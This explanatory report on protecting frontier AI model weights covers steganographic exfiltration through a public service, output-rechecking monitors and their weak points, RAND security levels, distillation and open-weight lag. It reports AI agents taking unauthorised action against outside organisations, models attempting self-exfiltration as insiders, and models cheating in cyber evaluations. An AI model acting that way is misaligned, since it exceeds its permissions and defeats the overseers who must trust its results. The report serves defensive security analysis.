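| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11× | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost less than two points on the exam when it was compressed 14× and then retrained on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text in its original training. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the abilities came from the compressed weights. The exam score may understate the damage, because the compressed model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. On average, it assigned about a third less probability to the correct next token.

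The larger model lost 22 points when compressed by a factor of 11. Brown and colleagues retrained it on only 50 million tokens, so a thief with more computing power might recover some of that loss. They also suggest that larger models are easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B might shrink by a factor of 160. They based that figure only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and didn't test whether the compressed model still worked.

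Compression by a factor of 100 is therefore speculative, but a developer setting an egress limit should probably assume at least a factor of ten, since a state could spend far more on retraining than these researchers did. If the developer already stores the weights at 4 bits each, *S* is smaller and a thief can't compress them as much further.

### Theft through the public service

Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft through a public AI service. In their scenario, the thief has taken over the servers but can't send the weights out openly, because the developer checks that outgoing data looks normal. So the thief hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to fake customer accounts. Hiding data inside something that looks innocent is called steganography.

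The rate of theft is the data each account receives per day, times the number of accounts, times the share of the data that can hide something. If the chance of detection is *p* each day, the thief gets the whole file undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *T* is in days. Brown and colleagues assumed a model of 3.6 terabytes, 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million daily users, a hidden share of one tenth, and compression by a factor of 32. These assumptions give the following copying times:

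| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32× |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | Under 4 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The benefit of compression depends on the daily chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues set at 0.1%. At that rate, a thief using text and images would succeed 89% of the time without compression, even though the theft would take 118 days, and 99.6% of the time with compression. If the developer raised the daily chance of detection to 5%, the uncompressed theft would almost never succeed, but the compressed one would still succeed 83% of the time.

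These inputs are rough guesses. The factor of 32 is higher than any in the exam results above, and the calculation assumes that the chance of detection doesn't depend on how much data the thief sends. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the hijacked servers, which the developer might notice.

A developer can generate images, speech and video on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model need to send out only text. This doesn't work if the language model produces the images or speech itself.

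Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights:

- **Making them harder to compress.** They retrained a 1.5-billion-weight model to have fewer patterns that compression could use. This raised the cost of compressing it by only 3–10%.
- **Changing them regularly.** The developer can rearrange the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this cheaply for one layer, though recovering a whole model was much harder.
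- **Marking them.** They hid a code in the weights that recorded when and where a copy was in use. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

Brown and colleagues favour the marks because they are cheap and fairly robust. A mark can help the developer trace a stolen copy and find the weak point, but it doesn't slow the theft or get the weights back. The test was milder than their own scenario, in which the thief compresses the model severely and retrains it on far more text. They didn't test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose.

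### Checking the model's answers

The hidden share is easier to reduce because a language model's answers are largely reproducible. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software uses a random number to choose one. If the developer records the random numbers, it can rerun the request and should get almost exactly the same answer. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues, tiny rounding differences between runs made more than one choice possible for only about 2% of tokens.

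One proposed defense is a separate, well-protected server that reruns a random sample of the model's answers and flags tokens that the model would have been unlikely to produce. A thief can then hide data only in the few token choices that the server would accept. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

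Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the outgoing information available to a thief, which makes copying at least 200 times slower. Copying a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

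This comparison assumes a thief who can fill every answer with stolen data. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the thief could use only a tenth of the traffic even without the check, so the check would slow that theft by a smaller factor. The prompts were also ordinary, whereas a thief would look for prompts that leave more choices open. The false alarm rate is unclear because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. Per million checks, the first means fewer than 10,000 false alarms and the second means 100.

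The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers. This works only if the thief can't predict the sample, change the records or the random numbers, or take over the checking server. A thief who can hijack the main service might also manage one of these, so the checking server needs stronger protection than the service it checks. The method detects hidden data but doesn't stop it from leaving unless the developer holds answers back until they pass.

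### Reading the weights from the chips

A thief may be able to bypass the public service and read the weights from the chips that run the model. The risk is greater for developers that rent machines in someone else's data centre. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers thieves who can reach the chips' memory or the connections between chips from outside the developer's own software. It points out that confidential computing restricts who can read this memory but doesn't encrypt the weights stored there.

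Standard software keeps the weights in large, orderly blocks, so someone with a raw copy of the memory can work out how the pieces fit together. CloakLM scatters the weights and keeps the map of their locations on the developer's side. It also fills the connection to the chip with dummy traffic to slow down anyone trying to copy the memory through that connection.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8, 14 and 30 billion weights, using Nvidia L40S chips. The dummy traffic increased the time needed to extract 48 gigabytes more than tenfold, from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes. That is still too little time for most security teams to respond.

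The scattering probably matters more. In about eight hours, the researchers could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from a memory copy, but not even 64 megabytes of one protected by CloakLM. CloakLM added about a second per gigabyte to loading time and didn't noticeably slow the models' answers.

The researchers tried to reassemble the weights by testing different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. A thief might find a faster method, such as looking for patterns in the weights, and Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually get around the defence. They also only simulated intercepting data on its way to the chip, and used a small classifier for that test. CloakLM offers no protection if the thief controls the developer's own server, which stores the map.

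### Why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits

RAND's team reported a "heated debate" among experts about limiting the output of systems that can access the weights. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it.

Both groups could be right about different systems. An isolated research system doesn't need to send out much data, so a strict limit would cause little disruption. Such a limit is harder to impose on a popular public service. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, 100 million users receiving ten pages each would get about 3 terabytes of text a day, close to the size of the model. Adding one image per user brings the total to about 150 terabytes, more than 40 times the model's size. A limit low enough to delay a theft by weeks would cut off most of the service's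 customers.

The developer can still limit each server separately. If 1,000 servers share the 3 terabytes of text equally, each sends 3 gigabytes a day, and a thief who controls only one needs more than three years to copy the uncompressed model. A thief who can change the software on all 1,000 needs little more than a day if stolen data can replace the answers entirely. Checking the answers would restrict what a thief can hide in this traffic, which the developer can't reduce.

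The 2025 and 2026 studies partly support both sides of the debate. Compression makes any given limit less effective, while checking answers could make limits useful even for a busy service. But the tests used models far smaller than frontier models, and none involved a real attacker trying to get past a developer's defences.

### Copies the limit doesn't cover

An egress limit doesn't apply to a drive that someone carries out of the building. A thief who has copied 2 terabytes of weights onto a drive can leave with it in a few minutes, whereas sending them over the network would take 20 days. Guarding against this kind of theft requires searches, disabled ports and rules against working alone.

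The limit protects only the copies behind it, like the restricted interfaces at SL3. The developer therefore has to calculate the copying time for every copy, including backups and any on a customer's premises, and use the shortest time. If the public service is limited to 100 gigabytes a day but a forgotten backup has an unrestricted 10-gigabit link, the copying time is 27 minutes.

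## Why the required level should depend on what the model can do

Finding every copy of the weights, limiting outgoing data and moving research behind restricted interfaces all cost money and slow a company down. For many models, these measures aren't worth it. Stealing a model that writes passable advertising copy costs the developer money but affects almost nobody else, whereas stealing one that can help design a pathogen could lead to a great many deaths.

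The burden on a company rises steeply from level to level. RAND's team expected SL4 to require much bigger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic and runs the research group Palisade Research, guessed in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he admitted that this estimate wasn't well calibrated. When it introduced its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that stronger protection may also slow innovation and give fewer people access to what the models can do.

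The harm from a theft grows with the model's abilities, but a file of dangerous weights costs about as much to guard as a harmless file of the same size. At some level of ability, the next step up in security therefore becomes worth its price. Suppose that step costs an extra *C* a year and lowers the annual chance of theft from *P*₁ to *P*₂, and that *H* is the expected harm from one theft. The step is worth taking when

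(*P*₁ − *P*₂) × *H* > *C*

As a hypothetical example, if the step costs $2 billion a year and cuts the chance of theft from 25% to 5%, it is worth its cost once *H* exceeds $10 billion. In principle, a capability threshold is the level of ability at which *H* passes that point. Nobody can calculate *H* that precisely, so in practice developers describe the ability in words.

A developer that decides case by case would be choosing safeguards when it already has a finished model and a launch date to meet. In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described its original thresholds as if-then commitments meant to make the company treat safeguards as a requirement for launch. It reported that these commitments led it to build stronger safeguards. Publishing a threshold also lets outsiders object if it is too high, which matters because the developer bears *C*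 while other people would suffer most of *H*.

### Who would steal it, and what for

*H* depends on who the thief is. For each kind of thief, the expected harm in a year is

chance of theft × chance of misuse after theft × damage from the misuse

and the total is the sum over all kinds of thief.

A model that can guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon is most useful to people who couldn't otherwise make one, such as terrorist groups and lone attackers. A criminal gang might steal the model to sell, and a disgruntled employee might copy it. A state that wants biological weapons gains less from the model because it can hire biologists. Most of the thieves to guard against are therefore in RAND's class OC3, which suggests the model needs SL3.

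If a model can do the work of a team of AI researchers, a criminal gang that stole it could run a few copies, but wouldn't have the enormous computing power needed to train better models with their help. A state may have that computing power, and could use the stolen model to catch up with the developer or overtake it. The developer's security therefore has to stop intelligence services, which points to SL4 or SL5.

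The figures below are made up. The percentage in brackets is the annual chance of theft, and it's higher for states in the last row because they would try harder.

| Model and thief | Chance of misuse after theft | Damage | Expected yearly harm at SL2 | At SL3 | At SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon model, criminals and terrorists | 5% | $1 trillion | $10 billion (20%) | $1 billion (2%) | $0.5 billion (1%) |
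| Weapon model, states | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $0.3 billion (30%) | $0.25 billion (25%) | $0.05 billion (5%) |
| Research model, criminals and terrorists | 0.2% | $5 trillion | $2 billion (20%) | $0.2 billion (2%) | $0.1 billion (1%) |
| Research model, states | 20% | $5 trillion | $800 billion (80%) | $700 billion (70%) | $300 billion (30%) |

For the weapon model, moving from SL2 to SL3 removes about $9 billion of expected harm a year, and moving from SL3 to SL4 removes only another $0.7 billion. If SL4 costs $2 billion a year more than SL3, the upgrade isn't worth it. For the research model, expected harm at SL3 is about $700 billion a year, and SL4 removes $400 billion of that. The remaining $300 billion or so is still almost 30 times the weapon model's expected harm at SL2, which is an argument for SL5, or for not building the research model yet.

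The result for the weapon model depends heavily on the 0.1% chance of misuse after a state's theft. This figure is based on the assumption that states keep the stolen model to themselves, but a state's copy could leak, or an official could pass it to a friendly militia. If the chance were above 0.75%, SL4 would be worth its $2 billion for this model too.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses similar reasoning to recommend security levels. For weapons, it recommends SL2 with some additions, which it calls "2+". It argues that a leak could do great damage because some of these threats are hard to defend against, but that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable of an OC3 theft.

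This assumes that whoever steals the weights will also carry out the attack, but they could be different people. A gang that can break in could publish the weights, making them available to even the least capable terrorist. The disagreement with SL3 may be smaller in practice, since the additions to SL2 include dedicated insider-risk teams and trial attacks that imitate well-resourced groups. An earlier version of the framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, recommended SL2 without additions, even though it described the damage in much the same way. Choosing a level based on these reasons therefore takes a good deal of judgement.

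Google DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but expects automated defences and other adaptation to limit the damage. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI research, partly because it expects much of the speed-up to come from the systems around the model, which a thief wouldn't get with the weights. It recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate a research team's work. SL4 looks too low by Google DeepMind's own reasoning, because a state that understood what such a model could do would presumably make stealing it a top priority, and SL4 isn't meant to stop theft that a state prioritises so highly. Ladish called for SL5 because he expected the leading states to single out the leading AI companies.

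### Attackers with better tools

Capable models also make theft easier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks and measures the length of each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) tracks the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and two models it tested that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt.

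AISI also built a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. A later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. The later version also completed a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it.

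These networks had no defenders, the models started with access, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded developer. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones, which suggests that hardening was still effective at the time.

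As attackers get better tools, each RAND security level can require more measures. In 2024 RAND's experts gave amateurs (OC1) at most a 20% chance of finding and using a zero-day. If a model can now find one for them, that attack becomes realistic for OC1, and under RAND's rule the measures against it belong at SL1 instead of SL2. A developer that has implemented only the 2024 measures for a level may therefore no longer meet that level's objective.

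This pressure comes from the best model that attackers can use, whichever company made it, so a developer can face stronger attacks even if it hasn't improved its own model. Defenders can use these models too. AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of their own research platform, and a frontier developer can use its newest model to search its own systems before outsiders have access to it. It's not clear which side gains more, since a thief needs only one way in but the developer has to find and fix all of them.

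### The model as an insider

Developers now let models write code, run experiments and monitor other models, which requires giving them access to internal systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude writes over 80% of the company's code. A malicious employee could direct a model with this access to hand over its own weights, or the model could try to copy itself out without being asked. In 2026, OpenAI and AISI disclosed that AI agents in their tests had taken unauthorised action against outside organisations.

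Google DeepMind counts self-exfiltration among the risks that weight security should reduce. It uses RAND's levels for this, but notes that RAND didn't design them for self-exfiltration. The levels fit this risk poorly, especially at OC3, because a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, working with a researcher's login, would have both a criminal gang's skills and an insider's access.

Unlike a human insider, a model can run as thousands of copies at once, and if one copy is inclined to break a rule, the others probably are too. SL3's requirement that two people approve changes to sensitive code loses much of its value if both rely on the same model to check the code. Restricted interfaces and egress limits remain more effective because they work the same way for a person and a program.

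### Protection that takes longer to build than the model

One objection to waiting for a threshold is that some protections take years to build, while a developer can train a new model in months.

A developer can respond by acting on an earlier signal. Google DeepMind sets what it calls alert thresholds, designed to go off if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. How early the alarm has to be depends on how fast models improve. If ability doubles every *d* months and the protection takes *L* months to build, the alarm has to go off at 1/2^(*L*/*d*) of the dangerous level. Suppose that level is reliably completing hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. With AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, the alarm would have to go off at these task lengths:

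| Time needed to build the protection | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 year | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 years | 1 hour 46 minutes | 12 minutes |

An alarm like this can give enough warning to put RAND's 2026 controls for SL3 in place, which should take six to 12 months, but not to build a shielded data centre, which takes three years. To allow three years at the faster rate, the alarm would have to go off at 12 minutes, and AISI puts Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, at 16 minutes. AISI also warns that its trend is not a forecast, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have already exceeded it.

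The better reply is that a developer can start the slow work, such as buildings and chips, based on a forecast, and use the threshold to decide when the finished protection has to be in use. It may end up paying for a building it didn't need, or didn't need yet. But the restrictions that slow researchers down only start once the threshold is near, so much of the argument for proportional security still holds.

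### Abilities that tests miss

Thresholds also work only if someone can tell when a model has reached them, which Anthropic found harder than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and there are more powerful models by the time such a trial ends.

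The results of AISI's tests depend heavily on the set-up. To keep its results comparable over time, AISI normally stops a model after 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a task length for them. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which presumably inflates some scores.

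A developer doesn't need proof that a model has a dangerous ability before it tightens security. In the example above, SL3 reduces the expected harm from the weapon model by about $9 billion a year. If SL3 costs $1 billion a year more than SL2, it is worth adopting if the chance that the model has the ability is more than about one in nine. Anthropic has in effect followed this reasoning, applying the stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. But it also found that such uncertainty does little to persuade other companies and governments to act.

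### Weights that nobody has tested yet

Thieves can copy a model's weights long before the test results come in. Google DeepMind, for example, carries out its main capability assessment before a new model's first external release, but employees may already have been using the model for some time by then.

Developers may never test some models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists several kinds that stay inside the company: versions without refusal training, which staff use for evaluations; models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour; and models fine-tuned on dangerous material to find out how much harm a misused copy could do. Some of these would be more useful to a terrorist than anything the company sells. A rule that applies only to models about to be released would not cover them.

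In 2024, RAND's team suggested protecting potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further. It proposes that developers keep an inventory of their internal models, automatically sort them by risk, and protect any model riskier than the company's best public one well enough to stop an OC4 operation. It gives OpenAI credit for requiring safeguards during development for models that the company forecasts will reach its highest threshold. But a forecast doesn't help with a model that nobody thought to examine, or with a clearly dangerous one that may not reach the threshold.

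### What a thief can add later

A stolen model may become more capable than it was when tested, because a thief could keep the weights for years and fine-tune them, connect them to better tools, or spend more on running them. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further through the simulated company network as it used more tokens, up to the test's limit of 100 million, and expected it to improve beyond that. Ladish pointed out that anyone willing to steal a model is unlikely to be careful with it, so they probably wouldn't follow the developer's plans for using it safely.

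*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that capability thresholds may need to be lower for open-weight models, because publishing the weights gives every kind of user access at once and nobody can deny access to dangerous users. The same is true of a stolen model if the thief publishes it. The framework also suggests that the thresholds for open models could rise over time as users find and report problems, but a thief who keeps a stolen model private won't report the problems he finds.

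The developer therefore has to assess the model as a well-equipped thief would use it, after fine-tuning and with good tools. Google DeepMind tries to do this and says its tests have to be conservative, because others may work much harder than it does to get dangerous abilities out of a model. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than Google. That is probably right about criminals, but less certain about a state that has just stolen the model. Tests also can't include techniques invented two years later, and a developer can't improve the protection of weights that have already been stolen.

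### Early warnings, margins and default protection

Early warnings fail when a model's capabilities jump ahead of the trend. Google DeepMind says it may adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. It may also reset an alert that a model has set off, if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the dangerous level is far away. A reset is sensible if that judgement is correct, but a company in a hurry will be tempted to make it regardless.

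A safety margin means treating a model as dangerous when it is close to having a dangerous capability, which requires a way to measure how close it is. For hacking, the length of the tasks a model can complete is a rough measure. For biological weapons, the criterion is whether the model gives real help to a novice, which doesn't provide such a measure, so the size of the margin is mostly a matter of opinion.

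Applying strict security by default doesn't depend on any test result, so it is the safest of these remedies, but also the most expensive. A developer has many experimental models, most of them harmless, and strictly securing them all would bring back the costs that proportional security was meant to avoid. The developer can reduce those costs by first identifying models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, such as small ones trained on ordinary data.

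From the start of training, a developer can protect each new frontier model at least as strictly as its predecessor, and more strictly if forecasts of its capabilities call for it. The developer then relaxes the protection only when tests show that it's safe to, so a missed or unfinished test leaves the model overprotected rather than underprotected.

Matching security to capability doesn't help a developer that can't reach the level its model needs. Anthropic reported that its ASL-3 safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost, but that the protections its old policy implied for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Such a developer can delay the model, get help from a government, or proceed with a higher risk of theft than it considers acceptable.

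## What weight security is worth when capabilities spread by other routes

Rivals can match a model without stealing its weights, either by training on its answers or by learning the methods behind it, and some then publish what they have built. A developer can therefore spend billions guarding its weights, and another company can still publish an equally capable model a few months later. If this keeps happening, the security can look like a waste of money.

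### Training on a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A company sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that this let them develop their own models faster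 and more cheaply.

The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hide where requests come from, spread their requests over many accounts, and switched routes when a provider blocked one. Anthropic had earlier accused three of the six companies of using roughly 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer could also reach.

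The agencies described the campaigns in detail but published much less evidence for them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they infer that the Chinese government knew of the campaigns and offer no direct evidence that it organised them. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two were released in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

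Egress limits do little against distillation. Ten billion tokens of text take up about 40 gigabytes, or 2% of the size of a two-terabyte model, and they leave as normal answers to customers. The agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. This could slow distillers down, but wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers too.

A distilled model learns to do what the answers demonstrate. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because they also show the method. Providers often hide a model's original reasoning, so the companies reportedly asked models to write out the reasoning behind answers the models had already given.

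Distillation doesn't copy the weights, and the new model may be poor at anything not covered by the questions used to train it. Distillation also passes on little of what the provider's safeguards block. A company that wants a model's knowledge of nerve agents has to get the answers past the provider's filters, while a thief with the weights can bypass them. Outsiders can't distil a model that its developer uses only internally. But the original's refusals are easily lost in distillation, and Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards.

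A distiller needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. The agencies say DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that DeepSeek itself excluded its earlier research and experiments from the figure, and that analysts put its spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A terrorist group that could afford to run a stolen model therefore couldn't produce a comparable one by distillation, and would have to wait for a company to do so and publish the weights.

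### Leaked methods

A rival can also learn how a developer built its model. In a RAND study published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems "algorithmic insights". One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had stolen this technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though the theft wouldn't have given it a working model.

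Ideas are harder to guard than weights mainly because they are small. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which modern language models depend on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. An egress limit can't stop that. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Researchers can use a model without being able to read its weights, but they have to know a method to apply it, and they still know it when they leave for a competitor.

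The study lists 44 attack vectors, most from RAND's work on weights. Six are new: former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights. The experts thought even amateurs could succeed through former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems, since these attacks rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

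RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) include the measures for weights at the same level and add others:

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important devices |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; no personal devices or portable drives for research |
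| ISL4 | Encryption that separates the compartments; strict travel rules; false information planted to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment; no remote work; living quarters on site |

The main defence is to divide the research into compartments so that no single person can give away all of it. This hinders research more at the higher security levels because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

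A leaked method is most useful to a company or state that already has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and that company or state still needs time to train a model. Securing the weights also gives the methods some protection, because a thief can work out some of them from the weights.

Secrecy also loses value as other researchers make their own discoveries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $12.5 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

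### Openly released models

An open-weight model gives thieves a free alternative to stealing a closed model of the same ability. Researchers measure how far open models trail closed ones by how much earlier a closed model reached the same score.

| Ability | Lag of open models | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
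| Long attacks on simulated networks | 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking overall | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

The first figure covers models released since January 2026 and comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months, so there is no sign in these figures that open models are catching up overall, though they may be in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.AI released in June 2026, and found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on long ones. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models. The October estimate that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives for the newer GLM-5.3 is near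 the top of AISI's range, but Epoch AI used different tests.

These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, is 148 to 159 points, wider than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

A four-month lag also doesn't mean that open models will match today's best closed model in four months. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) gives an example from June 2026, using a combined test score from the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models,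 although it was probably the best open one.

Open models could fall further behind closed ones if developers got better at preventing distillation. Z.AI and Moonshot AI make two of the leading families of open models, GLM and Kimi, and the American agencies accuse both companies of distilling closed models. The lag could also grow if companies stopped publishing weights. Alibaba, known for its open Qwen models, already offers some of its stronger models only as a hosted service.

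### What a four-month delay buys

If an equivalent open model will appear anyway, weight security only delays attackers' access until then. Suppose a developer releases a hosted model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and an open model matches it four months later. Hospitals start using the hosted model to find and fix their flaws the day it is released, and criminals attack as soon as they have a copy of either model. The table shows the share of flaws that would still be unfixed when the attacks begin, depending on how quickly the hospitals work.

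| When criminals get the ability | Flaws left if hospitals fix 20% of the remainder each month | Flaws left if they fix 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Release day, by theft | 100% | 100% |
| Two months later, by theft | 64% | 96% |
| Four months later, from the open model | 41% | 92% |

Preventing a theft on release day more than halves the number of flaws criminals find if defenders repair flaws quickly. If repairs are slow, criminals still find nearly all of the flaws, so preventing the theft mostly delays their attacks. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly says of open models that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

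The delay is longer if the weights are stolen before release. If criminals steal them two months before the hospitals get access to the model, they gain the ability six months earlier than they would from the open model, and for the first two of those months the hospitals can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems. This is a good reason to protect a model during training and testing, and to give defenders early access to it.

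Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability prevents some harm even when nobody can use the time to prepare. Suppose a model that helps people make biological weapons would cause $30 billion of expected harm a year once freely available. If thieves publish its weights today and an open equivalent is four months away, the theft causes about $10 billion of extra harm. If the equivalent were five years away, the theft would cause $150 billion. The developer should weigh the cost of better security against this extra harm, so an expensive security level can be hard to justify when an open equivalent is coming soon. Most of the cost recurs every year, but so does the benefit if the developer protects each new model and keeps thieves four months behind.

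A delay could be worth much more for a model that automates AI research. If the model makes research ten times faster, its developer can do 40 months of ordinary research in four months, though a shortage of chips would probably keep the gain well below tenfold. A state that stole the weights on the first day, and had similar computing power, could keep pace. The lag might also be longer than four months, because outsiders can't distil the answers of a model that its developer uses only internally. Whether anyone else benefits depends on how the developer uses its lead. It could spend some of those months testing the next model more carefully, or it could build that model sooner.

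### Abilities with a longer or shorter lag

An average lag can overstate or understate how far open models trail in a particular dangerous ability. In the biological example, the extra harm from a theft would be $10 billion with a four-month lag and $30 billion with a 12-month lag. None of the estimates above measures how far open models trail in helping people make biological weapons.

The lag may be longer for dangerous biological knowledge. The six companies allegedly targeted mostly commercial abilities, such as coding, reasoning and customer service. Filters on hosted models should make dangerous biological knowledge harder to distil, and the developer of an open model can leave it out of the training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But a less careful company could publish a model that includes it, so the lag might not last.

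Some hacking abilities are already available in models that anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The attacks covered six releases of Firefox and cost roughly $1,000 each. Guarding a closed model that can do the same wouldn't keep this ability from criminals, because they can download GLM-5.3.

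The closed model may still need strong protection for its other abilities. AISI described the improvements in hacking by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it had seen. A jump like that can put a closed model far ahead on long attacks even if open models match it on easier tasks. A developer therefore needs to estimate how far open models lag behind its own for each dangerous ability, and should base its security on the ability where a theft would add the most harm.

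## How company policies tie security to capability thresholds

Developers' published policies start from capability thresholds, though they leave some room for that kind of estimate. They differ most in what the company must do if a model crosses a threshold before the required security is in place.

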